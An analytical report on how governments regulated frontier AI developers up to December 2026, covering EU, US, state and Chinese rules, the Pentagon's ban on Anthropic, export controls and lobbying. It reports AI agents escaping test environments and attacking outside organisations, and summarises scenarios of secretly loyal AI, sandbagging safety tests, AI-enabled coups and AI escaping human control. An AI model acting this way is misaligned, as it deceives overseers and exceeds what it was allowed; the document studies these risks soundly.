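In four of the seven disputes, the security argument softened or delayed the action against the companies. It strengthened the case for action in 1942, against Standard Oil, and in 1998. The difference seems to depend on what the military feared. The military protected suppliers whose work it did not want interrupted, but it opposed a merger that would have left it with fewer suppliers. These are only the disputes in which officials made their views known, and a decision never to open a case would leave much less evidence.

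The two AT&T cases are the most useful comparison, because the company and the argument were nearly the same in both. In the 1950s the Defense Department persuaded the Justice Department to accept a mild settlement. In 1981 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, asked the Justice Department to drop the new case, and William Baxter, who ran its antitrust division, refused. By then other companies were carrying long-distance calls, so the government depended on AT&T somewhat less. But the military still thought the break-up dangerous, and a different official in Baxter's post might well have agreed to drop the case.

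## How governments have responded to frontier AI developers, to December 2026

Governments noticed the companies that train the most capable AI models much sooner than American officials noticed Standard Oil. European and Chinese officials were drafting rules for AI before most people had used a chatbot. But by early December 2026 the European Union had not fined or restricted any of these companies under its AI law, and the United States had no general federal law on them. The American government did act very fast twice that year, both times against the same company and under statutes that Congress had passed to address other dangers.

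The release of ChatGPT by the American company OpenAI on 30 November 2022 is a convenient starting point for measuring these delays. It is an early one, because OpenAI could not then have withheld anything a government needed. A stricter measure might start when the American armed forces began to rely on such models, in which case several of the rules below would count as early.

### The European Union

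The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The draft classified AI systems by use, with strict duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so it had no obvious place for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add separate duties for these models while considering the bill. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments tried to replace these duties with codes of conduct, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral. The attempt failed, and the Act became law in 2024. Much as Collingridge would have expected, the Commission had recognised AI early but had not foreseen how the industry would develop.

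The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). An amending law of July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028.

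The AI Office, which supervises these companies for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office asked how companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into other organisations' systems. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

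No fine or order had followed by early December. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, but a spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. The Commission may have a weak case, because the break-ins happened during testing and the Act exempts some research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

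Four months is too short to judge the Commission's use of its powers. The more avoidable delay was the earlier two years, when the Act was in force but nobody could penalise a general-purpose developer under it.

### The United States

The Senate questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2023, and he suggested that the government license the most powerful models. That October, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers of very large models to report their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the only federal requirement aimed at these companies lasted about fifteen months.

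The states have gone further. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to state officials. California's requirements took effect in January 2026, and New York's will take effect in January 2027. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), an Illinois law will soon require developers to hire independent auditors. State antitrust laws had little effect on Standard Oil because they stopped at the state border, but a disclosure law can have more effect outside its state, since anyone can read a safety framework that a company publishes for California.

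Federal officials have mostly relied on persuasion and investigations. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The accord is voluntary and focuses on internal and external auditors who would assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The next day an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The agency had announced no result by early December.

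The elections of 3 November 2026 may change this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' new majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 votes in a full House. The Democrats will therefore need Republican help even if they agree among themselves, and AP has so far found no consensus among them on what a federal law should contain or whether it should override state laws.

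### China

Chinese regulators dealt with Ant's lending years after Alipay had become indispensable, but they moved early on AI. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet and is also the office of a Communist Party commission, published draft rules on AI-generated text, images and video in January 2022. It issued the final version five days before ChatGPT's release. In July 2023 it issued measures on generative AI, which took effect that August. A company must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public.

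Baidu, a Chinese search company, presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after officials approved it. Several competitors released their own chatbots the same day.

The Party also has people inside companies. Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate Party branches, and the state sometimes buys a small stake that carries special rights. In April 2021 a firm owned by state bodies bought 1 per cent of an important Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, which has since become one of China's largest AI developers. The stake gave the firm the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, and it chose a government official. A director can hear about a product while it is still being planned, which should shorten the recognition lag considerably.

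Even so, officials made concessions to the industry. The draft of April 2023 would have required everything a chatbot produced to be true and accurate. The final version called for companies to take measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted systems they did not offer to the public. Chinese regulators seldom announce refusals, so outsiders see the approvals but cannot tell how much companies had to change to get them.

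| Government | Recognition lag from ChatGPT's release | Decision lag | Enforcement lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | minus 19 months (Act proposed, April 2021) | 38 months (Act signed, June 2024) | 26 months before the Commission could enforce; no fine or order by December 2026 |
| United States, federal | 5½ months (Senate hearing, May 2023) | No general statute after nearly 43 months | Nothing to enforce |
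| California | 14 months (first bill, February 2024) | 20 months (second bill signed, September 2025) | 3 months before duties began |
| New York | 27 months (bill introduced, March 2025) | 9 months (signed, December 2025) | 12 months before duties begin |
| China | minus 10 months (draft rules, January 2022) | about 17 months (generative AI measures, July 2023) | under 2 months (first approved releases) |

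The last column makes California and New York look better than they should, because a company can have a legal duty without changing what it does. China is the only case in the table with a visible change in conduct, and its rule was the easiest to enforce, since a company could not launch without approval. The European decision lag was more than three years, compared with the two years that Congress needed for the Sherman Act, but the European legislators wrote 113 articles, while Congress left the meaning of its Act to the courts.

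### The Pentagon's ban on Claude

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first frontier developer to put its models on the American government's classified networks. It held a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI also received contracts, according to AFN's *Минобороны США выделило $200 млн американским ИИ-стартапам*, so the department had other potential suppliers.

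Anthropic refused to let anyone use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and rejected the US defence department's demand that it permit "all lawful use". On 27 February 2026 President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Hegseth made a formal determination four days later. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

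Hegseth relied on two procurement laws about suppliers who might sabotage equipment or hide unwanted functions in it. Anthropic challenged the use of each law in a different court, with opposite results.

- Section 3252 of the military code covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 27 August a district judge in California set aside the designation, because a company that openly enforces the terms of its contract is not behaving as an adversary.
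- The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under this law by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that training a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates how it works, whatever the trainer's motives.

The appeals court had evidence that Claude had once refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had once said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the department feared soldiers could die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation. That fear is reasonable, but the court's reading of the law covers far more than that situation. National Law Review points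 out that almost any supplier who can update its software, or cut off a customer who does not pay, could now count as a risk. The dissenting judge objected that the government could ban any contractor whose lawful terms it disliked.

The ban was still in force in early December. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

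The government had plenty of power to punish Anthropic but did not get what it had asked for. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and the appeals court noted reports that the company's valuation had passed $900 billion since the ban. The department could do without Claude because OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the announcement. Without a substitute, the department would have had to either accept Anthropic's terms or take a much harsher measure, such as trying to compel the company to supply a different model.

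### Export controls on a chatbot

In June the government made Anthropic withdraw two new models. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and only selected customers could use it.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone. The letter gave no details of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against misuse in hacking. It said it had examined the method and found that it exposed only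 minor, known flaws, which other companies' models could also find.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter: a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies, and a regulation against exports to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither fits the order well. The regulation covers a short list of countries, but the order applied equally to Canadians and Russians. A chatbot user also receives answers rather than the model itself, and the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export.

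Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that a foreign company could send a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. It finds this unconvincing because export rules already let foreigners in the United States receive finished software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

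On 26 June a second letter allowed certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but it did not mention Fable 5. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the whole shutdown lasted nineteen days. A customer with employees in Canada had sued on 23 June, but Ramzanali and Lenhart attribute the end of the restrictions to informal negotiation.

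The order also affected OpenAI, which had not received it. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. On 8 July Axios reported that officials had cleared a general release. OpenAI might have agreed to the request anyway, but it had just seen a competitor receive the order.

### Speed and accountability

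*Presidential Regulation* (2025), by the American law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, defines this way of governing as a president's use of his own constitutional or statutory powers to regulate the economy "in ways not explicitly contemplated or directed by Congress". According to a review in the law journal Jotwell, it appeals to presidents because judges review a president's acts less closely than an agency's, and because presidents need not publish a draft and invite comments. Presidents of both parties have governed this way, and the article's examples include Biden's AI order. Meyer and Sitaraman attribute the practice's growth to deadlock in Congress, broader theories of presidential power, and judges who defer less to agencies than they used to but still defer to presidents in foreign affairs.

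Strictly speaking, an agency issued the letter of 12 June, not the president. The distinction matters little here because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the ordinary procedures for making and challenging rules. The September accord is even further from normal lawmaking, since Trump used no legal power and the companies can leave when they like.

Under the earlier model of waiting, fast action has an advantage because a restriction that officials can lift after nineteen days is a much smaller commitment than a statute that may last for decades. If Fable 5 had given hackers a dangerous new capability, few people would have wanted to wait thirty-eight months for a law. But because the order is secret, it is hard to learn whether it achieved anything. Anthropic says the danger was trivial, and the government has published no evidence to the contrary, so outsiders cannot tell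 who is right.

An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review of models for up to thirty days before release, under a group led by the National Security Agency, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The White House then kept the details secret. About a hundred organisations had early access by August, but officials had not published the criteria for choosing them. De Mooy asks five questions that help identify what is missing: which models the government will review, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn.

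The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary in name only. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, accepts that another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos. It objects to the lack of limits on this power: a president could, for example, let one party's campaign use a new model before the other's. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) similarly warns that officials who approve models in advance will punish companies they dislike.

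Neither argument shows that the administration acted out of spite in June. The evidence about the Pentagon's motives is also mixed. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the California judge found that the department had punished Anthropic for its criticism. The appeals court found that the department had acted because of the dispute over contract terms, and noted that it had kept doing business with Anthropic through the company's years of public advocacy on safety.

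Ramzanali and Lenhart think that improvised measures of this kind create problems that accumulate, which they call regulatory debt. They take the idea from software, where programmers who are short of time patch old code instead of rewriting it, and each patch makes the next change harder. They argue that American governments have done the same with technology since the 1970s, passing narrow privacy laws after particular scandals and leaving the rest to laws for other industries. Congress passed one such law, which protects video rental records, after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. AI companies now depend on data and cloud computing from markets that Congress never properly regulated, so a law about a few developers would leave many of the problems untouched. Ramzanali and Lenhart propose a new expert agency as the remedy.

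They illustrate the point with FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an equivalent for AI in the summer of 2026, and Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea. But FINRA enforces statutes that Congress passed and works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, while an AI version would have no such statutes or agency behind it.

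The argument explains well why officials used export law in June, when no statute let them suspend a dangerous model openly. It is less convincing as a complete account of delay. The European Union had much less of this debt because it had already passed broad laws on data protection and online platforms, yet it too had imposed no penalty on a frontier developer by December. A government also has reason to pass a narrow law first if the alternative is spending years creating an agency. Even Anthropic, which had just lost two products, wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process. Congress could create that process without first settling the rest of American technology policy.

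### Did the break-ins lead to binding rules?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. According to Kingdon's theory, shocks like these should open a policy window.

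Neither the US federal government nor the European Union had adopted a new binding rule by early December. The European Commission used powers it already had. In Washington the main result was the voluntary accord, followed by many bills. AP lists proposals for compulsory incident reports, continuous outside evaluation and a "kill switch" that would let a company stop its own systems. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on AI more capable than people. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. The bill would override only weaker state laws.

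California already required companies to report critical incidents when the agents escaped, and New York had passed its own requirement. The states had therefore led on incident reporting, although companies can report only what they notice. Virkkunen said that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

It is too early to call Congress's response a failure. In Banner's account, English legislators usually considered new rules within about a year of a fall in share prices, and a new Congress with different leaders will meet in January 2027.

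### Lobbying and election money

AI companies' spending on federal lobbying has grown quickly from a low base. OpenAI disclosed $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million, while Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent more than $26 million. OpenAI's 2025 spending was about 0.02 per cent of its revenue, almost exactly the share that Zingales calculated for Google in 2014.

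The sums raised for elections are much larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours a single light federal standard over state laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports stricter rules. Both figures predate most of the campaign, so the final totals will be higher.

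The industry's influence is easier to see in the content of laws than in whether they pass. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The law he signed a year later relies mainly on disclosure. New York's governor negotiated changes to the RAISE Act before signing it, which brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first offence from $10 million to $1 million. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the companies clearly wanted these changes, and the laws moved towards the companies' position. Nobody has shown that lobbying caused this, and both governors had their own reasons to avoid driving away a valuable industry.

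Other attempts to shape the law went badly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a clause, popular with much of the industry, that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for up to ten years. In late 2026 someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had privately shared with lawmakers. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that the bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure and incident reports, and let companies pay the evaluators of their models. After an outcry, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of the bill. Both episodes fit Culpepper's expectation that business loses influence when an issue has the public's attention.

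Private access to the president may matter more than any of this spending. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump in a phone call that a national AI regulator was a bad idea. The administration has not proposed one, but Trump had opposed regulating AI long before the call, so it may have changed nothing. Access seems more likely to have mattered for Nvidia, which designs most of the chips for training AI models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months for permission to sell an advanced chip to China, and the administration agreed in December 2025.

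The November results do not show what the election spending achieved, because Leading the Future supported candidates of both parties and committees of this kind often back people who are likely to win anyway.

### Leung's predictions after seven years

In 2019 Leung analysed AI using her model of how influence moves between states, firms and researchers. Four of the developments she expected can now be checked.

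She expected tighter laws, which the European Union, China and several American states have passed but Congress has not. By the model's own standard this counts as a success, because officials everywhere have tried harder to use the law. Outside China, there is still little evidence that the law has changed what companies do.

Leung's prediction that developers would face more pressure to serve defence has held up best. When she wrote, Google had recently let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage lapse after its employees protested, and it had promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Four leading developers took Pentagon contracts that year, and the Pentagon has since banned the one that insisted on its own conditions. Leung's model did not include the possibility that a government would treat a refusal as a threat to its supply chain.

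Export controls have also tightened overall, but not steadily. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, then relaxed its policy in 2025. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, although none had been shipped. In November the department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. These reversals fit Johansen and Kruck's model better than Leung's, because in theirs officials keep revising the balance between capability and control. The order against Fable 5 went further than either model implied, since it restricted Americans' use of an American product. Leung also had early evidence for her prediction about export controls. Only the year before she finished her thesis, Congress had passed the law that Commerce used in June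 2026. Officials had also already named AI as a candidate for control.

The prediction that researchers would lose influence is half right, because they have lost much of their influence over the technology but kept some over the rules. Researchers at universities and non-profit institutions can no longer build the leading models. Stanford University's AI Index credited industry with nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024. Researchers also have little say in the American government's reviews. De Mooy warns that a secret list of approved organisations leaves them with no standing to negotiate for access, and officials reportedly told the federal centre that tests AI models to stop publishing its assessments. But academics led the working group whose report shaped California's 2025 law. Leung's model allows for this remaining influence because it counts public concern as a resource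 for researchers.

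## Which assumptions carry over to frontier AI developers

Leung's model predicted what governments would attempt with AI better than it predicted whether they would succeed. The older models make more ambitious claims about outcomes, but they were designed for trading companies, railways and oil firms. They mostly assume that a company gains power slowly, that it needs the cooperation of many people, and that the state could close it by force if necessary. Several also assume that trouble comes as a crisis the country survives, and that companies and governments want different things. Some of these assumptions are already doubtful for frontier AI developers, while others would fail only if AI became much more capable.

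### Power that grows slowly enough to correct

Parliament changed its arrangements with the East India Company at least five times between 1773 and 1858, and each time it could see how the last change had worked. The delegation model depends on having this kind of time between changes, because the government recovers its powers in stages. Collingridge's advice to favour correctable decisions also depends on it, as do theories in which a legislature responds to one crisis before the next.

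AI improves faster than legislatures usually correct their mistakes. One measure of its pace is how quickly an existing ability becomes cheaper. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) put gains in the efficiency of AI software at roughly 400 per cent a year. Computing was also getting cheaper, so he expected any expensive ability to cost about a tenth as much within twelve months. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million when a legislature starts work on a bill would cost about $680 after 38 months, the time the European Union's AI Act took.

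But the price of things AI can already do is a poor measure of a company's power. It would miss a sudden new ability, and lower prices also help a leading developer's competitors. A technology can advance quickly without any one company pulling ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months.

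That could change if AI systems took over improving AI, since the first company to reach this point might leave its rivals far behind. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that models were getting closer to improving themselves without human help. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* discusses the essay and suggests that the change may be less than a year away, although it expects no single event that everyone would recognise. Such forecasts deserve some caution. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, cites "Amara's law", which says that people overestimate what a new technology will do soon and underestimate what it will do eventually.

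If one company's power grew in sudden jumps, the commitment problem would become more serious, because in Powell's model a large jump can provoke a clash that small steps would not. The government would have more reason to strike early, and the company would have more reason to hide its progress.

Fast progress also affects how a legislature should write rules. Ball points out that several laws and bills defined the frontier by the characteristics of a model, and some of these definitions missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier. He would regulate the company instead, because companies change less often than models. He also doubts that a single public regulator could adapt quickly enough. He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers who volunteer, and that certified developers gain protection from lawsuits over their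 customers' misuse. This would be a new delegation of public power, and the private bodies might compete for developers by being lenient. Ball's safeguards against that would depend on the government being able to tell which bodies were too lenient.

### Power that depends on many people

The historian William Dalrymple writes in the Indian newspaper DT Next that the East India Company's head office employed as few as 35 people for much of the eighteenth century, but that its army had about 200,000 men by 1803. The directors could not have conquered anything if the soldiers had refused to fight. Galbraith's countervailing power, Polanyi's double movement, and Acemoglu and Robinson's race between state and society all depend on people who can withhold something, usually their labour.

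*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in five steps that AI could end this dependence.

1. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse.
2. AI that surpasses the best human experts and can control robots could do their work.
3. Its developers or buyers could train it to obey one person, openly or in secret.
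4. A few people might have sole access to the best systems for hacking, planning and designing weapons.
5. So a small group, or even one person, could seize a state without persuading many others to help.

Open loyalty is most likely to benefit a head of state, who often commands the armed forces already and can demand that military robots follow his orders. In a war scare, officials might deploy the robots before anyone had decided how they should respond to illegal orders. Secret loyalty is more likely to benefit a company executive. The executive would order the AI systems that build the next generation to make it secretly loyal, and each generation would pass this loyalty on until an army bought one. Someone with sole access to advanced AI systems could also use them to hack military systems or have automated factories build weapons unnoticed. A coup does not have to involve most of the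 armed forces, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest stood aside.

Forethought says that all of this requires AI far beyond what existed in 2025. Researchers could then train a model to deceive people about its intentions, but only in basic ways that were easy to detect. AI systems' loyalties, whether open or secret, would also matter for a coup mainly after governments or armies had deployed AI widely. Governments could therefore reduce the danger before then by auditing models, buying from several developers, and ensuring that nobody could command enough military AI to stage a coup. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards.

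The third step also assumes that the person at the top can control the systems. OpenAI's own agents escaped its control in July 2026, which gives some reason to doubt this. Forethought answers that a coup might still succeed with AI that only appeared loyal, and that the AI might then take power for itself. That would still be a disaster, but the risk of it would give a cautious plotter less reason to begin.

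*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) warns that AI could concentrate power far more than anything has so far. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, thinks power could become concentrated without a coup. She told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that workers have some influence over employers and governments because almost everyone can sell their labour and nobody can confiscate it. Most people would lose that influence, she argued, if AI could do all valuable work.

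AI would also make it easier to buy labour. A billionaire who wants a million workers today has to find, persuade and organise people with the right skills, and large organisations become inefficient. With AI, the billionaire would mainly have to buy more chips. Hadshar adds that rapid change and deliberate confusion could leave the public unable to understand what was happening. She imagines a country that still holds elections while a small group makes the important decisions.

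Oil states offer some evidence, because their governments depend less on taxing their people and many treat those people badly. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before it found oil, or because it never relied on oil as heavily as the others. The second explanation would be much more worrying if a government came to rely almost entirely on taxes from AI companies.

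Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that armies buy new technology slowly. Hadshar replied that slow buyers have little practice at vetting new technology and may rush in an emergency, citing the speed of the Manhattan Project. Qureshi also expected governments to share out the wealth from AI. Hadshar expects this too, but thinks people who live on payments from the state have less power than people who can strike.

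Qureshi's best objection was that retired and unemployed people already vote, and democratic governments broadly look after them. Political power clearly does not depend only on paid work. Hadshar answered that most people do not live in democracies, and that beliefs about who deserves a vote could change quickly if AI produced most of what people read. Retired people today are also supported by the taxes of a working majority, and no democracy has existed without such a majority.

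AI developers still need researchers and engineers, as well as people to build data centres and make chips. But workers' refusal to cooperate has already become a weaker restraint, for reasons other than automation. Employee protests once drove Google out of a Pentagon project, but they did not stop it from returning to military work in 2025. If automation eventually removed the need for staff, resistance would have to come from voters, judges and rival companies, who would have to organise before the company or the government stopped needing anyone's labour.

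### Force and assets within the state's reach

AI developers have no armies, and much of their wealth is in buildings they cannot move. This matters because the obsolescing bargain and any plan for absorption both depend on the state's ability to take or close what a company has built.

Singh and Reuel describe several ways a government could use AI developers' need for computing power as leverage. It could cut off electricity to their data centres or threaten to, restrict chips, deny access to public computing, or require developers to use data centres that it controls. The International Energy Agency forecasts that data centres could use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, more than twice what they used when it made the forecast. Local opposition can also stop a data centre before it is built. Dalrymple reports that such opposition blocked or delayed 75 large projects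 worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026.

Cutting off electricity is a rather blunt measure because many data centres also serve other customers, who would lose their services. Private companies supply most American electricity, so the government would also need a legal power that could survive a challenge in court. Chips are a better point of control because developers need them in very large numbers, but the United States has changed its rules on selling them to China several times.

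A government can stop an AI company much more easily than it can take over what makes the company valuable. Someone can copy a trained model to another country, and the employees who know how to build the next one can leave. The chips also age within a few years. Seizing a data centre would therefore give the state less than seizing an oil field did. But the American government stopped two of Anthropic's models with a letter, so for some purposes it doesn't need to use force or take possession of anything.

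Most other governments have far less control, because the company's buildings, chips and executives are abroad. In 2022 Elon Musk declined to extend his Starlink satellite service near Russian-occupied Crimea, which reportedly caused a Ukrainian drone attack to fail. Ukraine could not seize the satellites. A country that runs its public services on a foreign AI model would be in much the same position.

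For the American and Chinese governments, the assumption would fail only if a company could build weapons before officials noticed. Building weapons currently takes many people and a long time, which makes secrecy nearly impossible. Forethought's scenario of a secret private army therefore depends on the company first automating both research and manufacturing.

### A state that can manage without the company

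A government can risk a clash with a company when it has another supplier. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, argues that governments are in a weaker position with AI than they were with the internet. The American government paid for the early internet and set its basic technical standards, so it already understood the technology when companies entered the field. Private laboratories built today's AI models with their own money. Governments therefore have less influence over what comes next and are less able to predict it, though Kim adds that the developers do not fully know either.

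Kim thinks governments can still set the rules. When genetically modified crops appeared in the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks, and who had to prove that a product was safe. They did this without building competing research programmes. This precedent is useful for AI in hiring or credit, but less useful for military AI, because defence ministries did not depend on genetically modified crops.

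It also matters whether the state has to replace one company or the whole industry. The Pentagon could ban Anthropic because it had OpenAI as a substitute. But the National Security Agency, part of the same department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in June to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Cairo Review adds that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency. This did not necessarily break the ban, because the department's deadline for removing Anthropic's products had not passed, but it suggests that officials found the best available model hard to give up.

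The American government can therefore manage without one developer while several others are nearly as good, but it could not easily manage without all of them, or without one that had moved far ahead. A government can prepare for this by building its own substitute early. China, for example, is building two satellite networks, with plans for more than 27,000 satellites, instead of relying on a private one like Starlink. This is expensive, but a government that waits until it needs a substitute may have to accept the company's terms.

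### Warnings that come in time

Theories in which laws follow crises apply only if people notice the crisis and the country survives it with a working legislature. The break-ins of July 2026 met both conditions, since they prompted bills in Congress and did limited damage.

AI could also become dangerous without any such event. Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them. A model with a secret loyalty could deliberately perform badly in safety tests so that outsiders underestimate it. If wealth and influence passed gradually to a few companies, no single day would mark the change, and Hadshar worries that fewer people would understand what was happening. People learn from a break-in that tests are unsafe, but they learn little about who will control the systems once they are safe.

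Other failures might be visible but too severe to learn from. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that AI far more capable than people would, by default, escape human control and probably cause human extinction. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned on this danger for years. Other researchers dispute the forecast, but even a much smaller probability would weaken the case for waiting.

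In the earlier model, a government should wait if the cost of a rule now, K, is greater than p(h + K′). Suppose that a rule costs 10 now or later (K = K′ = 10) and the chance of catastrophe, p, is 1 per cent. The government should act now if the harm, h, would be greater than 990, or 99 times the cost of the rule. Anyone can use this reasoning to justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough harm, so it needs some evidence that the probability is really as high as 1 per cent.

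If governments cannot rely on a survivable crisis, they have to tie rules to something they can measure beforehand. Britain set its limit on embryo research in days. OpenAI's safety framework sets capability levels in areas such as hacking and biology, and requires stronger controls when a model reaches them. Such thresholds could work in law, but at present the developer usually knows most about whether its model has crossed one.

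### Companies and governments that want different things

Capture theory assumes that a company's interests differ from the public's, and the bargaining models assume that one side's gain is often the other's loss. Singh and Reuel reject the idea of a simple contest. They describe four relationships and examine a case of each.

| Relationship | How it works | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The state strengthens a company | Subsidies, looser rules, protection from antitrust suits, priority for chips and electricity | American policy in 2025, including support for Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure |
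| The state weakens a company | Fines, audits, export controls, limits on data and computing | European laws on online platforms and AI |
| A company strengthens the state | Surveillance, military tools, propaganda, economic growth | DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that follows official censorship and supplies government services |
| A company weakens the state | Evading rules, lobbying, keeping models secret, threatening to relocate | Meta, whose platforms Russian operatives used to interfere in American elections |

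The Meta case is the least convincing, because the operatives did the interfering, not Meta. Singh and Reuel admit that they cannot tell whether a company like Meta undermines states deliberately or is only a channel for others. Meta's platforms also carried news that the Russian government wanted to suppress, until Russia banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022. The framework does not measure power, so it cannot show which side gained overall when several of these things happened at once. Singh and Reuel also say that what looks like a loss of state power may be a delay while governments adapt. Their cases, mostly from 2023 to 2025, are too recent to settle that.

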